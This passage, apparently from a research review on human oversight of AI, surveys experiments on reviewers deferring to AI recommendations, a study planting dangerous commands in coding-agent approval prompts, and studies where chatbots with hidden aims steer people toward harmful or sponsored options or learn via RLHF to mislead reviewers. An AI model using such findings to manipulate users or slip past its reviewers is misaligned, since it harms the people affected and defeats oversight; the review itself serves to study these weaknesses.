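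People given only a recommendation took an average of 29 seconds per puzzle, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds. Every group became better at telling whether the theme was present, but the group that explored the evidence improved most. A recommendation may therefore save time now but deprive reviewers of some practice that would make them better later.

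### Whether explanations help

Designers often add an explanation to a recommendation so that the reviewer can check the reasoning. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds social entrepreneurs. The 228 participants were 72 people connected with MIT Solve, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 156 students and recent graduates. They decided whether each of 48 entries should go on to the next round. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each entry.

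GPT-4 had already judged each entry on five criteria, three factual and two that called for personal judgement. Each participant worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, GPT-4's recommendations alone, or the recommendations with a written rationale. Participants agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time when they couldn't see its recommendations, 73% when they could, and 75% when they also saw a rationale. Separating the entries by what GPT-4 recommended shows a larger difference between the last two conditions.

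| GPT-4's recommendation | Passed by people without AI | Passed by people who saw the recommendation | Passed by people who also saw a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 76% | 56% | 44.5% |

The rationale increased deference only when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on a matter of judgement. The experts were as susceptible to this as the students and graduates. Lane and colleagues point out that the rationale isn't a record of how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. The model produces plausible text to go with the recommendation, and on a matter of judgement the entry may contain no fact that would show the text is wrong.

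GPT-4's strictness also made the human reviewers stricter. It passed only 42% of entries, because the researchers had set a confidence threshold that suited the organisers' aim of eliminating more than half of all submissions. Lane and colleagues call this threshold somewhat arbitrary. Reviewers without AI passed 68% of entries, those who saw GPT-4's recommendations passed 62%, and those who also saw its rationales passed 57%.

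Agreeing with the AI isn't necessarily a mistake. In a later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,002 decisions and also assessed their quality, using in-depth expert evaluations. People made better decisions with AI than without it. The AI's rationales made them more likely to follow its advice but didn't improve their decisions further, and may have led them to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. These assessments of quality rest on expert opinion of early-stage ideas, since nobody yet knew which ones would succeed.

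Other experiments, on tasks with known answers, found a similar effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) found that written explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, whether the predictions were right or wrong. People were about as accurate as when they saw the prediction alone, however persuasive the explanation was. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

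The effect of an AI's explanation seems to depend on whether the reader can evaluate it. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the AI was wrong, seeing its answer alone reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6%, and seeing a written explanation as well reduced it by 21.1%. Physicians were harder to mislead. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not significantly improve their accuracy, but it made their confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which can help them decide when to ask for a second opinion.

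The *AutoAnalysis* results don't necessarily contradict this evidence, even though people gained more from AI that explained itself. *AutoAnalysis* measured the gain by comparing people who had AI with people who didn't. If the AI is better at the task than the people using it, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their score, even if they catch fewer of its errors.

Feedback may determine whether people can use explanations to catch errors. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice and never learned the correct answers. When people received explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g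 = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, there was an estimated gain of 0.30, but this rests on only 24 results and is compatible with no gain. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Many reviewers at work resemble the participants without feedback, because they find out late, or never, which of their approvals were mistakes.

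### The planted dangerous command

The experiment closest to an approval prompt is one Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran if they did.

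The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full set of results:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

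The testers would have added little as a second check on auto mode. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. Like the pathologists and their AI, the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same cases.

Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue may explain the decline, but it can't account for most of the misses, because even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer used much higher detection rates, 100% for a fresh reviewer and 20% for an exhausted one.

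There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was using the study to justify a change to the product, although an outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions. The testers had none of their own code, data or reputation at risk. In the effort models of the previous section, a reviewer with nothing to lose has no reason to check, so developers working on their own projects might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

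Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show that any individual became less careful. The decline is a difference between people who saw the command early and people who saw it late. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when each tester would see it. If the timing wasn't random, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

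The largest omission is that Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in this experiment. Without that rate, the two percentages can't show how much better auto mode is than a person at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. A classifier that blocked 89% of all commands at random would have the same detection rate as auto mode and be useless, though auto mode clearly isn't like that, since developers get work done with it. The percentages do show that these testers, in these conditions, were a very weak safeguard. With more than a thousand participants, chance would move the 13.6% figure by only about two points in either direction.

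### Rare targets and long sessions

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half hour. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task modelled on screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

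Later work on luggage screening tasks attributed many of these extra misses to a change in criterion. People who rarely see a target want more evidence before they report one. This can be sensible according to the formula for the best threshold, but not if people ignore how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study could have come about in the same way. If the testers refused 4% of harmless commands early in a session and 0.8% later, their sensitivity would have stayed at about 0.8 and only their criterion would have changed. They could still tell good commands from bad ones as well as before but had become reluctant to refuse. If they instead refused 2% of harmless commands throughout, their sensitivity would have fallen from about 1.1 to 0.4. That would mean they had stopped reading properly, and encouraging them to refuse more often would mostly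 have produced false alarms. Determining which of these happened would require the false-alarm rate, which is missing.

Approval prompts differ from the classic vigilance tasks because developers see them while trying to finish something else, whereas Mackworth's participants had nothing to do except watch. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies of aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed over-reliance on automation to how people allocate their attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental workload is high. A reviewer may therefore do badly because other work competes for their attention or, even when well rested and not busy, because the job is dull.

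These problems are worse in deployment than in most experiments because AI errors are rarer. Half of the cases in the Pakistan trial and 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main part of the radiology study came with a planted error, which gave participants many chances to discover that the AI was unreliable. Someone who reviews a system that errs once in 1,000 proposals may work for days without seeing an error, and is poorly prepared when one appears.

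### When people reject good advice

People also reject advice they ought to accept. One reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm's judgement and prefer a human's, even if the algorithm is more accurate. Beck and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), who found that people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it outperformed humans overall. The people who judged hotel reviews may instead have rejected good advice because they were too confident in their own ability to spot fakes.

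Physicians may have missed even larger gains. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to a language model, in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians could consult the model but were not given a finished proposal to approve, so some may have missed good advice because they asked the wrong questions.

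According to *AI Consilium*, physicians with a language model outperformed those with conventional resources in two later trials, published in 2025 and 2026, but did not reliably outperform the model alone in either. In the 2026 trial, this was true whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

These findings are compatible with those on automation bias, because the conditions are often different. People tend to accept too much when checking is difficult, time is short, or the system has made no mistakes so far. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that junior staff and non-specialists are more likely to agree with an AI's wrong answer. People tend to reject too much after they have seen the system fail, or when they overrate their own ability. The order of events can also matter. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths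 before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors, although the first three figures their own participants saw did not affect them.

One visible failure can therefore turn a reviewer who accepts too much into one who rejects too much, without making them better at recognising the next bad proposal. What they reject may depend on whether a proposal contains something they can check. In the MIT Solve experiment, Lane and colleagues recorded participants' mouse clicks as a rough measure of how closely they engaged with each entry. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual grounds, participants who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had a rationale to compare with the entry. Some may have clicked more because they already disagreed and wanted evidence for their view.

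## Experiments on choosing among AI-prepared options and on AI persuasion

An AI that prepares a menu of options can influence a person's choice without recommending anything, because people compare the options with one another. The AI decides which options appear together, in what order, and which one takes effect if the person does nothing. The formal models of menus mostly assume that people pick the available option they value most. Experiments show how far people depart from that assumption, and how much further an AI can sway their choices by arguing for one option.

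### The mix and order of options

Image generators often show several pictures and let the user pick one. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, tested whether this format draws people towards the middle of a set. They showed 50 people sets of eight posters. Some sets ranged from very sparse to very busy designs, with two posters at the midpoint, while others contained only small variations on the midpoint. When asked which poster they liked most, people chose one of two midpoint designs 56% of the time in the varied sets and 34% of the time in the similar ones. Random choice would have given 25% in both.

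The two kinds of set are harder to compare than they appear, because the similar sets contained four posters at the midpoint and Chen and Jiao counted only two. If people picked the other two just as often, 68% of their choices fell at the midpoint, compared with 50% expected by chance. People still strongly favoured the middle in the varied sets, but the reason is uncertain. They may form an impression of the average poster and favour whatever resembles it, as Chen and Jiao propose, or they may avoid extremes. The sparsest and busiest posters may also have been worse. Chen and Jiao made the posters by hand to control how much they varied, so posters from a real image generator could give a different result.

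A decoy is an option that few people would choose but that makes another option look better. Suppose supplier A is cheap and supplier B is secure. Adding supplier C, which costs slightly more than B and is slightly less secure, gives the buyer an easy reason to prefer B, even though A and B have not changed. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports this effect in language models choosing between job candidates. It also cites studies in which the effect on people disappeared or reversed when the decoy was in the wrong place. Decoys are therefore an unreliable way to steer a human reviewer, but a decoy candidate may affect which names an AI shortlists before the reviewer sees the list.

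Defaults have a better record of changing what people choose. Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies in 2019 and found that making an option the default increased its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely between studies. Most of these were ordinary defaults, such as a pre-ticked box. A default chosen by an AI also acts as a recommendation.

The order of a list had modest effects on people's choices in recent studies. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had a chatbot put sponsored books first in a row of suggestions. People chose a sponsored book 26.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) found that users of a platform for casual work were about 10 percentage points less likely to mark the sixteenth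 recommendation as a favourite than the first. The platform didn't randomise the order, so the first recommendation may have been more suitable.

In *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), 348 people chose 10 to 15 items from a catalogue of 150 films, books or podcasts. ChatGPT sorted the catalogue for some participants, with or without information about their tastes, and others saw it in random order. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were. But everyone could browse all 150 items, and these measures would miss a shift from one popular film to another.

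The AI that prepares the options can also be biased by the order in which it sees them. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent chose the first product it saw in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when little else distinguished the products. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that order had almost no effect on most models, but one gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 percentage points. Shuffling the final options protects a reviewer from their own order bias, but it can't restore an option the AI dropped for appearing late in its input.

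### Agents that choose for people

An agent that chooses for the user leaves them with only one option. Matz and colleagues tested how this affects people's choices, first with data from 1,000 Facebook users. For each user, GPT-4o chose 50 times between two pages that the user already followed, and the researchers compared its selections with random picks from the same pairs. With no information about the user, GPT-4o favoured popular pages, which made its selections 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than the random picks. With a profile of the user, this difference fell to 0.08, but the selections covered a narrower range of topics.

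In the catalogue experiment, the researchers compared the agents' selections with what people had chosen for themselves. The agent without a user profile again chose much more popular items, and its selections were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than the users' own. The personalised agent's selections were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than the users' own, but less varied than those of the agent without a profile. Personalisation can therefore prevent an agent from giving everyone the same things, but it may give each person more of what they already like.

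*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that when people consulted an AI, their choices became more alike, and also more accurate on tasks with a right answer. This similarity is welcome when people are converging on the correct diagnosis, but not when a team asks an AI for three product designs because it wants something new.

### Shortlists that improve decisions

Restricting people to an AI's shortlist can also help them. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) used a method called conformal prediction to test a shortlist, or prediction set, that contains the right answer with a stated probability.

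The designers start with a classifier, which assigns a probability to each possible answer, and some calibration cases whose right answers are known. They score each case as 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the right answer, so a low score means the classifier did well on that case.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used 120 calibration images. To include the right answer 90% of the time, the designers would rank the 120 scores from lowest to highest and take the 109th as the cut-off, because 90% of 121 is 108.9. The shortlist for a new image x contains every answer y whose score is no higher than the cut-off q:

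$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - f_y(x) \le q\,\}$$

where f_y(x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to y. If the cut-off is 0.93, the shortlist includes every answer with a probability of at least 7%. A clear picture may produce a list of one, and a blurred picture a list of six.

The guarantee holds because the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images. The score of its right answer is therefore equally likely to take any of 121 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 109 is 109/121, or just over 90%. Even a poor classifier meets the guarantee, but its lists are longer and less useful.

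The 90% is an average over the calibration sets the designers might have drawn. With 120 images, the true rate for any one set will usually be between about 85% and 95%. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez use a stricter guarantee, which specifies how many calibration cases are needed to keep the rate within a chosen range.

In their experiment, 2,751 people sorted 1,200 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8%. Some participants had to choose from the shortlist, while others could also select "Other" and give an answer that wasn't on it. Those limited to the shortlist were more accurate at every setting of the guarantee that gave competitive results.

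The "Other" option helped only when the shortlist lacked the right answer and the person knew it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that this happened less often than people answering wrongly when the right answer was on the list. Some of those mistakes must have been wrong choices from within the list, which removing the "Other" option wouldn't prevent. The direct comparison between the groups with and without the option is stronger evidence that it did more harm than good.

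*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a series of linked decisions. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles, putting out one burning tile at a time. An AI scored every burning tile, and players could choose only tiles whose scores were close enough to the best. The researchers varied how close the scores had to be, from a limit that left players almost no choice but the top-scoring tile to one that let them pick any burning tile.

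At the best setting, fires spread to roughly 30% fewer tiles than when people played without help. People also did about 2% better than the AI alone, even though the AI was far better than unassisted players. The restriction stopped people from making their worst moves while leaving them enough freedom to improve on the AI's choice. They also didn't need to work out when to trust the AI, which people often do badly when reviewing a single recommendation.

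Shortlists can help even when people are free to ignore them. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. Users can tell from a long prediction set that the classifier is unsure.

### Where the guarantee stops

These results seem to contradict the setter model, in which reviewers regain control if they can choose something outside the proposal. The results differ from the model because the designers of these shortlists wanted people to find the right answer and checked the results against answers they already knew. Designers of other systems may have different aims or may not know the right answer.

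The guarantee requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. A hospital that replaces its scanner may break that condition without anyone noticing. Suppose reviewers choose correctly 95% of the time when the right answer is on the list. If the list contains the right answer in 95% of cases, they are right about 90% of the time overall. If it contains the right answer in only 80% of cases, they are right 76% of the time, the same as the unaided participants in the photograph experiment. However skilled they are, reviewers who must stay within the list can't choose a right answer that isn't on it.

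The guarantee is also an average over all cases and may not hold for each kind of case. If a list includes the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases and 45% of those with rare ones, and one patient in ten has a rare disease, the overall rate is exactly 90%. The expert's knowledge is then most likely to be useless for patients with rare diseases, who need it most, because their lists often omit the right diagnosis.

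*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way for an expert to use a prediction set is "underdefined". A valid guarantee shows how often such sets contain the right answer, but not how likely each item in the set is to be right. An expert with knowledge the classifier lacks therefore has no clear rule for combining that knowledge with the set.

The wildfire shortlists had no coverage guarantee. They contained the actions that the AI scored highly, and restricting the player to them helped because the scores reflected the player's goal. If the AI had learned to protect a timber company's land instead, it could have removed the tiles next to a village from the player's options. The player would then have chosen freely among moves that all served the company, and the game log would have contained no overrides.

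Conformal prediction offers some protection, because an outsider with a set of solved cases can check how often the right answer is among the options. That check isn't available when the options are plans, designs or purchases, since there may be no right answer. It also doesn't stop a system from listing the right answer and then persuading the person to reject it.

### A chatbot with something to sell

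Salvi and colleagues compared the effects of order and persuasion in the same task. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of eBooks to choose a book from a real catalogue, which they would receive after the study. One book in five, selected at random, was secretly sponsored. Some participants used a search engine, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting the promotion |
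|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column gives the share of the books participants named as promoted that were actually sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most participants noticed none. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, 22% noticed bias, and four in five of the books those participants named were sponsored.

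Arguments changed far more choices than the order of the options did, and the five models were about equally effective. The warning and labels lowered the rate by less than six points, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the model to hide its intentions lowered it by about 20 points, so trying to avoid detection reduces a system's influence somewhat.

People seem to have been content with the books. About a third kept their book when offered a dollar instead, and this share didn't differ significantly between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so a sponsored book was as likely to suit the reader as any other. The experiment therefore shows how easily a chatbot can move people between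 options of similar value, but doesn't test whether it can get them to accept something clearly worse.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful options directly. Its 233 participants each faced three imaginary situations. The financial group chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The emotional group decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

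Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A financial task might include a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but costly subscription fees. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the four options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

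All three assistants ran on GPT-4o and had information about the participant's personality. The neutral assistant was instructed to serve the participant's interests. The manipulative assistant had a hidden aim of leading the participant to one particular harmful option. It earned 100 points if the participant chose that option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. The third assistant had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics.

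| Task | Assistant | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Manipulative, with tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the manipulative one. The gap is large either way, at 26.5 percentage points on the abstract's figures and 33 on the others. The rate of harmful shifts with the neutral assistant is high partly because three of the four options were harmful, so someone who changed their mind for no good reason was likely to choose a harmful one.

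An assistant given only an aim moved people to a harmful option about as often as one also given the list of tactics. Most users noticed nothing wrong. In the financial group, 87% described the manipulative assistant as helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. However, the purchases and the needs behind them were imaginary. People shopping for themselves would know what they wanted and would lose real money by choosing badly.

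*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, found a similar pattern with more exceptions. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The model always argued for one side. The researchers either explicitly told it to use manipulative techniques or gave it only a covert goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the experiments measured what the conversation added to one-sided information.

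On policy questions, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when it had explicit instructions, compared with 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. However, the two versions were often equally effective, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs. A monitor that looks for manipulative language could therefore miss much of what changes people's minds.

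Gemini outperformed the cards most clearly on investments, less clearly on policy and least clearly on health. On health, the version with only a covert goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs people already held. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A measurement of how easily an AI steers British investors is therefore weak evidence of how easily it would steer Indian patients, and even weaker evidence of how easily it would steer officials or engineers at work.

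### What makes a model persuasive

In the largest of these experiments (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models that tried to change their view on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message written by the same model, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained.

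The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values were less persuasive than facts. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, and training a model with ten times as much computing added about 1.6 points.

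The information was often wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

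### Misleading output without a misleading aim

The assistants in these experiments were told to steer people, but a system can learn to mislead its reviewers without such instructions if its developers train it to produce work that people approve.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of them correctly, and reviewers approve 40 of the 50 correct answers and 20 of the 50 wrong ones. Training then strengthens whatever earned approval, which may include a confident tone, neat formatting and silence about doubts. Afterward the model still gets only half the questions right, but reviewers approve 45 of the correct answers and 33 of the wrong ones, so total approvals rise from 60 to 78. This can happen without the developers or the model intending to deceive anyone, because training rewards errors that reviewers miss in the same way as correct work.

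*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), models won more approval from human reviewers but were no better at the tasks. The reviewers had a few minutes to check computer programs or answers to questions about a long text. After the training, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some programs had become harder to read, or passed the simple tests that reviewers wrote while failing more thorough ones.

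In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Other changes in the update may have contributed.

In a more controlled test, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Among the open models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, though nobody had asked for less accuracy. This is a small-scale example of selection for passing inspection, and the loss of accuracy was also small.

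Learning from human reactions doesn't always make a model less accurate. When the same researchers trained open models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, and the models became no more persuasive. What a model learns depends on which replies the training rewards and on whether people can recognise the accurate ones. If reviewers have the time and means to check replies, their approval is a better guide to quality, and training is less likely to reward replies that only look good.

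### From shoppers and voters to trained reviewers

A trained reviewer would probably be harder to steer than most participants in these experiments, who had no professional duty to be right and little to lose. Someone choosing a free book has no reason to resist a friendly suggestion, whereas an engineer approving a change to a payment system has criteria to apply, colleagues to ask and a reputation to protect. The engineer can also check many answers with a test, which is rarely possible for political opinions.

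An approval prompt also gives an AI less opportunity to persuade, because the largest persuasive effects came from conversations and a reviewer at a prompt may see only a single line of text. This protection is weaker for a developer who has spent all day discussing a project with the agent before approving its work.

How many decisions a ten-point shift in opinion changes depends on how many people were already close to approving, so it need not be one in ten. Suppose reviewers rate their confidence in a proposal from 0 to 100 and approve anything at 50 or above. An argument that adds ten points changes the decision only for proposals that would have scored between 40 and 50. A disastrous proposal with a score of 5 would still fail. But a system that can choose what to propose, or reword a proposal until it nearly passes, can bring many more proposals into the 40-to-50 range, where the argument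 is enough to get them approved.

Training and warnings may also not be enough to protect people. The physicians in Pakistan had been trained to use language models, but flawed suggestions still lowered their scores. In the book experiment, more than half of the people who were warned exactly what to expect still chose a sponsored book. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that researchers have a limited understanding of how AI manipulation works and of whether AI is as good at producing false beliefs as true ones, and calls for more research under realistic conditions.

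Persuasion by volume of information may be a particular problem for conscientious reviewers, because they look for facts. If an agent supports a proposal with 25 claims and 62% are accurate, as in the GPT-4o conversations, nine or ten are wrong. If each claim takes a minute to check, a reviewer with ten minutes will check ten and probably find about four errors, which is enough reason to reject the proposal. A reviewer with thirty seconds will check none, and may take the number of claims as a sign that the proposal was carefully researched.

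## Records from deployed systems

Records from systems in daily use cover people doing their own jobs, often a very large number of them. A log can show every approval request, the user's answer, how long the user took to answer, and which kinds of request the user has switched off. It can't show whether the user read the request, and it leaves out any option the system considered but never proposed.

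Of the information missing from logs, outcomes are the hardest to recover. When a developer refuses a command, nobody learns whether it would have done harm, just as nobody learns whether a defendant kept in jail would have offended if released. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, calls this the selective label problem. Approved actions do have outcomes, but any damage may appear months later or never be logged. The most informative field studies therefore go beyond the log, for example by using random assignment, a second opinion on each decision, or records kept by somebody else.

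### What Claude Code users do with their prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more and approve many single commands by reflex.

That is plausible, because a plan states a purpose that users can compare with their own. But refusing a plan doesn't mean the same thing as refusing a command. A user who doesn't accept a plan can tell the agent to keep planning, so someone who only wants an extra test or a different file name probably counts as rejecting it. Much of the 39% could be people stating preferences rather than catching errors. Reading a plan carefully also protects the user only if the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan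 as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Many users have arranged to see fewer approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules cover anything run through a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had either used the mode without prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

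The 97% leaves out commands that run under a standing rule, because they produce no prompt. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 600 of them run under such rules, and the user refuses 12 of the other 400. The approval rate is 97%, but the user has decided on only 40% of the commands.

### What an approval rate can prove

If 1% of proposals are bad, a perfect reviewer, who rejects those and nothing else, approves 99%. By that standard, Claude Code's users look strict. Let p be the share of proposals that are bad, and let H and F be the shares of bad and good proposals that the reviewer rejects, as before. The approval rate is then

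$$A = 1 - pH - (1-p)F$$

A log gives A but not the other three quantities, so very different reviewers can produce the same rate. Each of the three reviewers in this table sees 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are bad.

| Reviewer | Bad proposals rejected | Good proposals rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every bad proposal but is overcautious | 100 | 200 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 3 | 297 | 97% |
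| Rejects only harmless commands they find untidy | 0 | 300 | 97% |

If the share of bad proposals is known from another source, a reviewer's rejection rate can be used to calculate the minimum share of bad proposals that get through. A reviewer who rejects 3% of proposals can catch at most 3 bad ones in every 100, so if 5% are bad, at least two-fifths of the bad ones get through.

Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, refusals later fell from seven in 100 prompts to three. The agent may have improved, leaving users less to refuse. But if 7% of its proposals were still bad, users must have approved at least four of every seven bad ones. The mix of users may also have changed, since people who tired of the prompts could switch to other modes.

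The most direct way to settle the question would be to have experts grade a random sample of approved commands. The sample would have to be large. If the reviewer catches half of the 100 bad proposals, the other 50 are among 9,700 approvals, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about five, give or take four or five by chance. Sampling mainly from commands that could do serious damage would find more bad ones for the same effort. Experts would also need to grade the refusals, to separate correct refusals from false alarms.

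Review times are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers take longer over more complex actions, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. These are signs of attention and don't measure accuracy, and if a team rewards long reviews, reviewers may just wait before clicking. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

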